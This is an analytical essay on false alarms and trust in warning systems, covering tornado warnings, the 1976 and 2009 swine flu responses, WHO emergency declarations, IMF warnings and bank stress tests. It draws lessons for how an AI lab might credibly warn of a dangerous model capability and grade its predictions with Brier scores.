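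People may have little evidence for judging whether a warning was false. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high. Whether a given stretch of coast floods in such a storm also depends on the tide and the shape of the shore and seabed, so flooding can differ greatly between neighbouring towns. Someone in the drier town could easily conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated. *False Alarms and Near Misses* recommends openness by the agencies to reduce such scepticism.

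The advice to explain close calls is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Trainor and colleagues found in a survey that how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action. Explaining a close call may improve people's opinion of forecasters without making them more likely to take shelter.

### When the disaster almost never comes

Most of this research concerns places where tornadoes are a familiar danger. Sawada and colleagues built a computer model of flood warnings to explore what happens when disasters are rarer. In the model, how well a community prepares depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings. Memory fades by half every 25 years. Trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood.

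In the model, where floods are frequent, memory of floods and trust in forecasters stay high, and false alarms do little damage. Behind high levees, memory fades and forecasters have few chances to regain trust, so how readily they warn matters much more. In one simulation with intermediate protection, a run of false alarms over about ten years reduced trust so much that a flood 12 years later did extra damage, even though the forecasters had predicted it correctly. The researchers built the cry-wolf effect into the model, so the results can't show that the effect exists and are more useful for showing where it would matter most. The researchers also acknowledge that the data do not fully support their account of trust.

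Events in Carnation, Washington, fit the model's prediction well. About 2,000 people live there, downstream of a 200-foot dam that has never failed. In July 2020, Nautilus reports, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had broken and told everyone to evacuate. Residents jammed the roads, and one stood in her driveway expecting to die. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor says nobody joined him when he drove up to the evacuation site during the alarms. The woman who had stood in her driveway says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

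This happened in only one town, and faulty equipment may damage trust differently from a forecaster's mistaken judgement. A single false alarm can also have opposite effects on different people. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a missile was on its way and took 38 minutes to correct the mistake. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms where tornadoes are common may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure.

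### From tornadoes to AI

An emergency warning from a frontier lab would be more like the dam siren than a tornado warning. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so people who had lost trust in the lab would have no such memory to make them heed its warning anyway, and the lab might wait years for a chance to prove itself right. One conspicuous false alarm would probably reduce trust in a lab more than the small effects measured for weather warnings suggest.

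Labs also start with less goodwill than the National Weather Service, which has no product to sell and gains nothing when people take shelter. Even so, some Americans think the Weather Service lies to them. If trust shapes how many false alarms people think they have had, as Trainor and colleagues found, then the three quarters of Americans who distrust AI leaders will probably think the labs' record is worse than it is. A better record might not change their minds quickly, since people's impressions of tornado warnings had little to do with the actual false alarm ratio.

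The labs' warnings also take longer to check. People soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, but most of the labs' warnings about danger are still unresolved. A lab could at least publish what became of each warning, including whether outsiders confirmed the capability, who fixed what, and how close anyone came to harm. The Hugging Face break-in was a close call, and it may have done more than any essay to make the general warnings about losing control believable.

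Tornado warnings are also much easier to act on. Most people can shelter for well under an hour at almost no expense, which may be why they tolerate so many false alarms. Electricity companies facing eleven weeks of repairs would be less tolerant. Their position is closer to that of the students deciding whether to salt roads, who had to weigh a known cost against a possible loss and did better when they were given a probability.

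A lab could therefore give a 40 per cent chance of a serious attack and recommend the repairs anyway. If no attack came, that wouldn't show the lab was wrong. But nobody can check a lab's percentages from a single emergency warning, whereas anyone can check a weather service's by counting how many of its 40 per cent forecasts came true. A lab that wanted to delay a rival would also have a reason to say 60 per cent instead.

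## What did disputed alarms do to public-health warnings?

An AI lab's position is more like a public-health agency's than a weather forecaster's. Pandemics come a few times a century, so an agency can't build a record of hundreds of warnings, and the precautions can cost billions. Flu alarms in 1976 and 2009 left many people thinking that officials had exaggerated. When the World Health Organization declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, many governments waited to act. There is little evidence that the earlier flu alarms caused this delay.

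### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from him and three others. Experts blamed a similar virus for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) recounts how investigators then looked for more cases in the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and other countries. By March they had found one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix.

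In 1976, CDC director David Sencer had little time to decide how to respond to swine flu. Sencer and Millar, two of the officials responsible for the vaccination campaign, recalled in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters they used to fertilise the hens' eggs in which they grew flu vaccine. One of the CDC's outside advisers wanted to stockpile vaccine without giving it to anyone. Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population, arguing that the government could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths. President Gerald Ford agreed and announced the campaign alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had invented the two polio vaccines.

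Manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which Sencer and Millar think made the public suspect that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began on 1 October. Three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic, apparently by coincidence. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, among people who had been vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death in two million vaccinations, but there was still no sign of the swine flu that the vaccine was meant to prevent. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and in February a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

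#### What went wrong

Califano asked Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong. They identified seven problems. Specialists were overconfident in theories based on little evidence, some had agendas that predated the outbreak, and health officials were too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. The government decided more than it had to and made no plans for reconsidering its decisions. Few people questioned the scientific reasoning or asked whether the campaign was practical. Officials gave little thought to the press or to their agencies' long-term credibility.

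Because of the roosters, the government had to decide quickly whether to produce vaccine, but not whether to inject it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated these decisions. The government could have made the vaccine at once and started injections only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar reply that the virus might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Some state officials who had doubted the plan claimed that they could have finished vaccinating within two months, but the virus did not spread, so their claim was never tested.

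Officials also refused to give Ford a probability. They called a pandemic a strong possibility with "probability unknown", and many of the scientists thought it unprofessional to put a number on a guess. By July, months had passed without another outbreak, which should have lowered anyone's estimate of the risk. But because nobody had given Ford an estimate, he had no obvious reason to change course.

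One of the CDC's advisers later explained the committee's reasoning with a table of four outcomes, like the forecasters' table of hits and misses. The only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination campaign. A campaign without a pandemic counted as a success for public health, so the table treated false alarms as harmless. It left out side effects and what a false alarm might do to the next warning.

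The comparison with 1918 probably made that damage worse. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody at the advisers' March meeting equated the new virus with the 1918 virus, and the speculation came from the news media. But the CDC had mentioned 1918 itself when it briefed reporters in February, and NBC illustrated the story that night with old photographs of people in masks.

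#### What it did to the next warning

A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists thought above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. But they thought the damage was mostly among doctors, journalists and people in Washington. The effect on the general public seemed small, though they admitted that nobody had good information about that effect.

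The government kept responding to flu. When a different strain broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, Califano allowed vaccination to resume for people at high risk, even though the available vaccine against that strain also contained the swine flu vaccine. The next federal plan, against "Russian flu", covered only high-risk groups. Its limited scope looks like a lesson learned, though Neustadt and Fineberg attributed it partly to the unsolved problem of lawsuits.

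### The 2009 pandemic

In June 2009, WHO's own journal interviewed Fineberg about why his study still mattered (*Swine flu of 1976*, 2009). The United States had reported a new H1N1 virus, also known as swine flu, on 18 April. A week later WHO's emergency committee of outside experts met for the first time, and WHO declared an international emergency. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, moving to phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale. *Global health security and the International Health Regulations* puts the deaths at over 18,000, with infections in virtually every country. That figure counts only laboratory-confirmed deaths, so the true toll was much higher.

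Whether this was a false alarm depends on what "pandemic" means. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* explains that WHO defined a pandemic by how far a disease had spread, not how severe it was. At the time of the declaration, WHO thought the illness was about as severe as seasonal flu, except that it hit healthy young people harder. WHO was right by its own definition, but badly wrong by the standard of the many people who expected a pandemic to kill on a huge scale. WHO had also recently removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from its website's description of a pandemic, and critics suspected that it had done so to make the declaration possible.

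#### The inquiries

The critics also asked who had profited. Governments had ordered millions of doses of vaccine and large stocks of antiviral drugs. In June 2010 an investigation in the BMJ, a medical journal, found that some of the scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made such drugs. On 24 June the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted a report by the British MP Paul Flynn. PACE (2010) concluded that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason, and that there were grave shortcomings in how openly officials had made decisions. IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010) reported that 60 of the 62 members who voted supported a resolution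 calling for more transparency.

Fineberg chaired WHO's own review, which reported in 2011. His committee found no evidence of malfeasance and said critics had produced no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it faulted WHO for failing to describe the disease's severity clearly and for keeping the names of its emergency committee secret during the pandemic. WHO had meant the secrecy to protect its advisers from outside pressure, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether those advisers had something to gain. The review's reassurance about commercial influence came about two years after the alarm.

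#### Did people stop listening?

Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of five countries by telephone (*Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries*, 2012). The table shows the share of adults who said in December 2009 or January 2010 that they had received each vaccine.

| Country | Pandemic vaccine | Seasonal flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 46% |
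| Mexico | 13% | 30% |
| France | 12% | 29% |
| China | 12% | 10% |
| Germany | 11% | 25% |

In France, Germany and Mexico, fewer than half as many people took the pandemic vaccine as took the ordinary one. The inquiries can't have caused this, because they came months later. It may not show distrust of WHO either, because the illness was mild and in many countries much of the vaccine arrived after the main wave of infections had peaked.

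Americans, who had lived through the 1976 campaign, were by far the most willing to take the 2009 swine flu vaccine. If 1976 had permanently taught them to ignore warnings about swine flu, uptake should have been much lower. This doesn't prove that the earlier false alarm did no harm, because 33 years had passed and Americans also had the most seasonal vaccinations.

Trust did matter to some extent. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, a review of 30 studies, describes an early 2010 survey of 1,010 Italian adults. Those who trusted the institutions' response to H1N1 were more likely to accept the vaccine, though some may have decided about the vaccine before forming a view of the institutions. A Swiss study, *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, distinguishes between trust in an institution's competence and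 trust in its motives, and describes a crisis in both after the pandemic. An honest false alarm mainly damages trust in competence, while the row about drug companies threatened trust in motives. Trust in motives may be harder to repair, because a better forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is honest.

French data come closest to measuring how the 2009 flu pandemic affected people's response to later health advice. Seasonal flu vaccination rose slightly during the pandemic in five of eight high-risk groups. It fell in most of the eight the next winter, then stayed fairly stable for several years. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* suggests that the controversy over mass vaccination may explain part of the fall. Some of it may also have been a return to normal after officials stopped urging everyone to get vaccinated. Uptake of a yearly flu shot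 is also a poor test of how people would respond to a new emergency.

### The alarm of January 2020

WHO's emergency committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 but did not recommend declaring an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the response for WHO, concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the procedures had been much too slow and that too many countries had decided to "wait and see" after the declaration. Tandon reported that the Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting. The Panel called February 2020 a "lost month" in which governments could have done much more to contain the virus. Many governments later competed for masks and medicines they had not bought earlier.

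#### Had WHO cried wolf?

The Panel's explanation was that governments had misunderstood the declaration. They failed to grasp that it was WHO's "loudest possible alarm", according to the Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). On 11 March WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, and that word got far more attention, even though it had no basis in the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these alarms, as Medical Xpress (2021) pointed out.

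Many governments acted in March, when WHO used the word "pandemic", rather than after its January declaration. If memories of 2009 had been the main problem, they should have discounted that word even more heavily than the declaration, because WHO had supposedly abused it in 2009. Their response slightly favours the Panel's explanation, but infections were also rising fast by March. The Panel found that governments took serious action only when cases rose dramatically, so they may have been responding to conditions in their own hospitals rather than to WHO.

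The Panel's evidence also warrants caution, because a minister who ignored an alarm would rather say that it was unclear than that he didn't believe it. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* noted that some governments, particularly in Asia and the Pacific, acted early on the same unclear alarm. Several of them had fought SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003, and probably needed less explanation from WHO.

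I suspect the earlier emergencies did some damage because officials learned from them that international emergencies happen elsewhere, not because the alarms were false. WHO had declared five before COVID-19: H1N1 in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. Apart from H1N1, these had required little of most governments, so an official in Europe could have believed all five and still drawn that lesson. A proper test of the cry-wolf explanation would check whether the countries that wasted the most money in 2009 were slower in February 2020, after allowing for their experience of SARS and how early the virus reached them. Until then, the explanation that the alarm had unclear consequences has more support, and the cry-wolf explanation is plausible but unproven.

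### A second level

Governments responded by amending the regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency. The changes took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. The new level is for a disease that is spreading widely between countries, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies. WHO can now declare a pandemic emergency, but it can't make anyone act on it. The amendments gave it no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

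#### Who decides

WHO's director-general decides whether there is an emergency, and the emergency committee only advises. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) sets out the steps. The director-general assesses the evidence, most of which comes from the affected country, and consults its government. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the director-general asks the committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, a separate procedure allows the director-general to decide without the country's consent. The recommendations aren't binding, but a government that imposes stricter measures must justify them on health grounds and report them to WHO within 48 hours.

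#### Ebola in 2026

WHO ended its mpox emergency in early September 2025, two weeks before the new rules took effect. It declared the first emergency under those rules on 17 May 2026, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, caused the outbreak. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency before calling the committee, which WHO (2026) said had never happened. The committee met two days later and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

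In May, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo, although doctors suspected 246 more. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital within a day. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) argued, correctly, that this pointed to a much larger outbreak. By 24 November Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), and the emergency was still in force.

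WHO also gave different countries different advice. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the risk very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for everyone else. WHO told countries with cases to investigate every suspected case within 24 hours and monitor each patient's contacts for 21 days. It told distant countries mainly to prepare for sick travellers, and it advised against stopping flights or refusing entry.

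Uganda reported no new cases between 16 July and late August, and WHO's committee praised the country's rapid control of the disease. But in Congo the epidemic kept growing, and WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The United States banned travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries. Earlier cuts in American health aid also led to the loss of workers who might have spotted the outbreak sooner, according to Völkerrechtsblog. These governments seem to have accepted that the danger was real, but they ignored WHO's advice or failed to pay for the response.

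### What a lab could learn

The 2009 dispute shows that hidden interests can discredit a warning even if nobody proves that they influenced it. I think it would have helped if WHO had named its advisers and their industry ties at the start, though I can only infer that this would have prevented the row. Disclosure would help an AI lab less because, unlike an adviser paid by a drug company, the lab can't step aside when its own business is involved.

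WHO's experience weakens the case for graded warning levels. Its six phases made matters worse in 2009 because the top one described how far a virus had spread, while the public wanted to know how deadly it was. An AI scale that rated a model's capabilities but not the expected harm could mislead people in the same way. Having two levels let WHO declare an emergency quickly in 2026 without suggesting another COVID-19. But the United States and Canada restricted travel anyway, so there is no evidence yet that governments respond more sensibly to two levels than to one.

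The Panel's findings support telling listeners what to do, but they don't show how much difference it makes. Uganda's success in 2026 fits the idea, but its experience with earlier Ebola outbreaks, including the one that gave the Bundibugyo virus its name, may also explain it. Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to separate decisions is also untested, but it would suit the grid warning well. The government could have electricity companies order parts and plan the work immediately, then wait for its own testers to confirm the capability before any company shuts down equipment.

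Those who report a danger may also be penalized for it. Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness, but other countries then turned away people who lived there. Völkerrechtsblog warns that such restrictions discourage countries from reporting the next outbreak openly. Similarly, a lab that reported a dangerous model could be banned from releasing it while a rival that had kept quiet went on selling its own.

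## How do financial authorities warn without being ignored or causing a panic?

A financial regulator's warning that a bank might fail can cause it to fail. Forecasters and health agencies mostly don't have this problem. A virus, for example, doesn't spread faster because WHO has declared an emergency. If regulators name a bank, its depositors may rush to withdraw their money and bring it down, but if they warn vaguely, people ignore them.

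In the European Central Bank (ECB) article *Communication for financial crisis prevention*, Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that central banks can trigger a risk by overstating it and lose credibility by warning too early or too late. The balance is hard to get right even in routine reports. Of 86 readers who answered a survey about the ECB's twice-yearly report on financial dangers, more than half thought it overstated some risks and almost 40 per cent thought it understated some.

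### How a warning can cause a failure

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and loans that will eventually bring in $95 million, so it can pay everyone if they wait. But if it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar. Once depositors withdraw more than about $22 million, the bank loses so much on these sales that it can't repay the rest. A depositor who expects more than 22 per cent of the money to be withdrawn should withdraw too, even if the bank was sound that morning. A vague warning may not change what depositors expect of each other, but a precise one from a regulator probably will, because each depositor knows that the others have heard it.

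Silicon Valley Bank started a run on its deposits on 8 March 2023, when it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The bank was already unhealthy because of other large losses, but it also made the announcement before it had secured the money it needed.

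A lab's warning could make a danger worse in a similar way. Rivals who learn that a capability is achievable may hurry to build it, especially if each expects the others to hurry. Spies and criminals would learn which company has a model worth stealing. Investors might also sell shares in electricity or technology companies, which would be costly but, unlike a race or a theft, wouldn't make an attack on the grid much more likely. The lab in the invented case therefore has a good reason to say little. But if it says only that AI may soon threaten critical infrastructure, no electricity company will begin eleven weeks of repairs.

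Auditors provide some evidence on how often a warning causes the failure it predicts, because they name companies in trouble every year. American auditors must include a going-concern opinion in the audit report if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Research on American companies has generally found that eight or nine in ten of those that receive one don't go bankrupt within a year, a slightly worse false-alarm ratio than for tornado warnings. Some of these false alarms may have prevented a bankruptcy by frightening an owner into putting in more money. Roughly half of the companies that do go bankrupt had no such opinion beforehand.

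Companies that receive a going-concern opinion from their auditors fail much more often than others, but they were in worse shape to begin with. To find out whether the opinion itself did harm, researchers have to compare them with equally troubled companies that didn't receive one, and the auditors may have known things that the accounts don't show. Studies that try to account for this disagree about whether the opinion is self-fulfilling, and those that find an effect tend to find a small one. Some effect is plausible, since many loan agreements let a lender demand its money back after such an opinion. But lenders can negotiate with the company, while a bank's depositors can withdraw their money in an afternoon. A warning is probably safer when the people who might react badly to it need months to do so. That may be true of rival labs trying to catch up, but a thief might be able to act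 sooner.

### Vague warnings before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn countries of danger. It gave few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). One of its regular reports identified many of the right risks, but described them in general terms, without estimating the possible losses, and surrounded them with reassurance. In April 2007 it cautioned that financial risks had shifted, then called the foundations of global stability "strong".

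Most officials and staff heard the IMF warn of a different danger, a sudden collapse of the dollar. But in the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety.

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave a much more specific warning at a conference in August 2005. He explained how a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to each other and cause a full-blown crisis. He called this unlikely but very costly, which is the sort of danger that can justify acting on a doubtful warning. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work in response. Most colleagues who later tried to explain this said they had thought the danger improbable. Others thought rival departments hadn't wanted Rajan to take the lead on financial matters.

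The evaluators blamed groupthink, poor coordination and fear. Several senior staff said voicing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and many believed their managers would side with a powerful government in any dispute. Even inside the IMF, almost half of the economists surveyed in departments that dealt with individual countries seldom or never used the report containing the warnings.

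The IMF was more candid with weaker countries. Since 2001 it had run an exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis, but it left out rich countries, partly because telling them they were on the list would have been uncomfortable. After the 2008 crisis, staff designed a new version with the benefit of hindsight. When they applied it to data from 2006, it flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland.

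A clearer warning might not have worked either. The US government refused repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 for a full IMF examination of its financial system. In April 2008 the IMF finally gave a number, estimating that losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist. By that summer the IMF's managers were saying the worst news was over, shortly before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

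In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) spoke of discussing dangers frankly in private when they could not do so in public. Private warnings are less likely to cause a panic, but they are also easier for a government to ignore because nobody outside knows about them.

### Do markets panic when central banks sound gloomy?

Many central banks publish regular reports on financial stability, and their governors give speeches about it. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011), in *Central bank communication on financial stability*, examined more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews on the subject from 37 central banks between 1996 and 2009. They used software to score how optimistic each text was. Then they compared the share prices of banks and other financial companies with what a statistical model would have predicted if the central bank had said nothing.

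After a report, shares moved in the direction of its tone by an average of 0.27 per cent on the first day and up to 1.6 per cent within ten weeks. Speeches usually moved shares less than reports did, but during the crisis they moved them more. The table shows how far shares had moved in the direction of the central bank's view after 25 trading days.

| | Reports | Speeches and interviews |
|---|---|---|
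| Before the crisis | 2.1% | 0.5% (could be chance) |
| During the crisis, from September 2007 | −0.6% (could be chance) | 1.9% |

Born and colleagues suggest that the difference between reports and speeches has to do with timing. Reports are published on a known schedule, so the release of one doesn't cause alarm. But a governor chooses when to give a speech about financial stability, so giving one is a sign that something may be wrong.

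Most of the lasting effect came from optimistic texts. In the first four days after a pessimistic report, shares fell in about six cases out of ten, by an average of 0.7 per cent, but after four weeks the average effect had vanished. Share prices also became steadier after pessimistic reports. The reports may not have caused this, because they tended to follow turbulent periods, which often calm down anyway.

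Gloomy reports therefore didn't start panics, at least on average. But central banks decide what to publish, and they may well have left out whatever they thought most likely to cause a panic, so the study can't show that it is safe to name a failing bank.

Repetition seems to weaken a warning. A governor's speech moved share prices by about 1.3 per cent in the direction of its tone if there was no other speech in the 60 days before or after it. Speeches that came in clusters had no such effect and were followed by more volatile prices. Governors probably speak more often in troubled times, which could explain part of this difference. Still, a lab could reasonably put its routine concerns in a report published on a fixed date, so that an unscheduled warning stands out.

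### The American stress test of 2009

By early 2009 investors suspected that several large American banks were insolvent, but they couldn't tell which. Supervisors responded with a stress test, which estimated how much each bank would lose in a bad scenario and whether it would have enough capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) left to keep lending. The test covered the 19 largest banking companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. In the bad scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent in 2009 and house prices fell by another 22 per cent.

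On 7 May the supervisors announced that ten of the 19 banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. Shares in those ten banks rose, although such precise bad news might have started a run. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, calculated that over three days the shares gained about 13 per cent more than market movements would explain.

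The most likely reason is that investors had feared worse, since forecasts of the total ran from $100 billion to $200 billion. Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse than the others. That finding is rather fragile, because it rests on 18 banks and an indirect measure of investors' expectations, and the effect disappears without that measure. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the results moved share prices at all.

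The same banks' shares had risen even more in February, by about 25 per cent over three days, before anyone had seen a result. On those days the Treasury explained the terms on which it would provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, indicated that the government wouldn't use the test to nationalise banks. The cost of insuring debt against default also fell for the weaker banks relative to the stronger ones. Bondholders had little reason to care about the exact terms for shareholders, so Bernanke's reassurance probably had an effect separate from the Treasury's terms. Investors seem to have responded more to the government's plans for weak banks than to the test results.

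### The European stress test of 2010

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors tested 91 banks the following year and published the results on 23 July (CEBS, 2010). Only seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. Analysts had thought the figure could be as high as €90 billion, The Irish Times reported in *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Another 20 banks passed by less than one percentage point, according to *EU bank stress tests* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

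Ireland's two biggest banks both passed. To pass, a bank needed capital worth at least 6 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets, and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) finished the bad scenario with 6.5 per cent, according to interest.co.nz. Even that result assumed AIB would complete a €7.4 billion plan to raise more capital by the end of the year, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out. Ireland's central bank said both banks' plans were sufficient for the time being.

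Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue programme, largely because of its banks. The government took majority control of AIB in December. In March 2011 a tougher Irish test found that the country's banks needed another €24 billion.

Investors believed the American test but not the European one, although both found less trouble than analysts had expected and both published figures for each bank. Neither the good news nor the published detail alone can therefore explain the difference. The American scenario wasn't especially harsh either. It assumed unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, below the actual rate of 9.3 per cent.

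The American supervisors found a problem at more than half of the banks they tested, which made it hard to accuse them of hiding problems. More than 150 specialists from three federal agencies examined all 19 banks at once, using the same assumptions, so they could challenge a bank's estimate if it looked too optimistic beside the others'. In Europe, national supervisors did much of the testing, often on banks whose health they had already vouched for.

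The European test also left out the danger that worried investors most, a default by a European government. It included losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep. Including a default would have made the test more realistic, but it would also have signaled to investors that officials thought one was possible. CEBS faced the double bind and chose a test that was too mild to reassure investors for long.

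The backstops also differed. The US Treasury had explained in advance how it would supply capital. In Europe, some countries had arrangements in place, while others only announced that money was available. Ireland's government had promised to support its banks but couldn't afford to. In a passage quoted by euinside, CEBS cautioned that the good results partly reflected continued government support.

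Two tests are too few to show how much each difference mattered, and the Americans were also lucky that their economy soon began to recover. The evidence is strongest for the backstop, because share prices responded strongly when officials explained it.

### Act or explain

After the crisis the European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for dangers to the whole financial system. The Board can't give orders, but a government or regulator that receives a formal recommendation from it must report what it has done or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". The reply goes to the Board and other EU institutions, and the public learns about it mainly from the Board's published assessments.

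The rule applies to recommendations but not to simple warnings, and the Board's work on housing shows why that matters. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their property markets. Several then took steps, possibly because of the warnings, but three years later the Board judged that six of the eight still hadn't done enough, and sent those six recommendations that they had to answer.

In its published assessments, the Board has mostly judged recipients to be fully or largely compliant. These ratings are weaker evidence that its recommendations work than they seem. The heads of the national central banks sit on the Board, so some of the bodies it assesses help to run it. A regulator can also be rated compliant for something it would have done anyway. And compliance doesn't show that following the recommendation made a crisis less likely.

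The rule's more certain benefit is that a named person must give a reason for any refusal. To explain in writing why the grid doesn't need repairs, for example, an official has to at least read the warning.

### What a lab could borrow

American regulators published their test's assumptions, its method and a figure for each bank. A lab can't publish instructions for attacking a power grid, but it could publish how it tested the model, how often the attack succeeded and what result would prove the warning wrong, and give the rest to government testers. Those testers could also run the same exercises on every frontier lab's models at the same time. If several labs' models showed the capability, officials could announce the danger without identifying one company for thieves to target, and a lab that had reported honestly wouldn't be the only one under suspicion.

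The lab and the government should also have help ready before the public hears the warning. For the grid, that would mean securing the model against theft, preparing the repair instructions and settling who pays the $5 billion. They could hardly do all this in the two weeks they have to decide, so most of it would have to be in place before any emergency. Even then, this help would do less than a backstop does for a bank. Depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to run, so a believable promise may be enough to end a panic. But a promise to pay for repairs doesn't stop a model from attacking the grid during the repairs.

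Only a government can require other people to answer a warning, but a lab could require its own executives to do so. If one of its researchers reported a dangerous capability, the executives would have to reply in writing within a few days, saying what they would do or why they would do nothing. The IMF had no such rule when Rajan gave his speech, and the evaluators found that it wasn't clear who should follow up his warning.

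## Can a lab rebuild a damaged record by itself?

A lab can track how accurate its warnings turn out to be, or give up something valuable to show that it means them, without anyone's permission. Tracking accuracy mainly addresses doubts about the lab's competence, while giving something up is meant to address doubts about its motives, which are harder to answer.

### Grading a lab's predictions

Many of the labs' warnings are still undecided, partly because nobody said at the start what would settle them. A lab could avoid this by attaching a date, a probability and a test to each prediction. For example, it could replace "AI may soon threaten critical infrastructure", which nobody can grade, with "there is a 70 per cent chance that by 30 June a rival will release a model able to take over a simulated grid". It would also have to name the simulation so that others could check the result.

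Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. They take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then they average over all the predictions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The lab in the invented case might have made these four predictions:

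| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers reproduce the grid attack within 30 days | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| A rival releases a model with the same capability by 30 June | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Electricity companies finish the repairs in eleven weeks | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Criminals attack a real grid this way by the end of the year | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

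The total is 0.55, so the lab's Brier score is 0.55 / 4, or about 0.14. If it had called all four events certain, it would have scored 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50 per cent every time.

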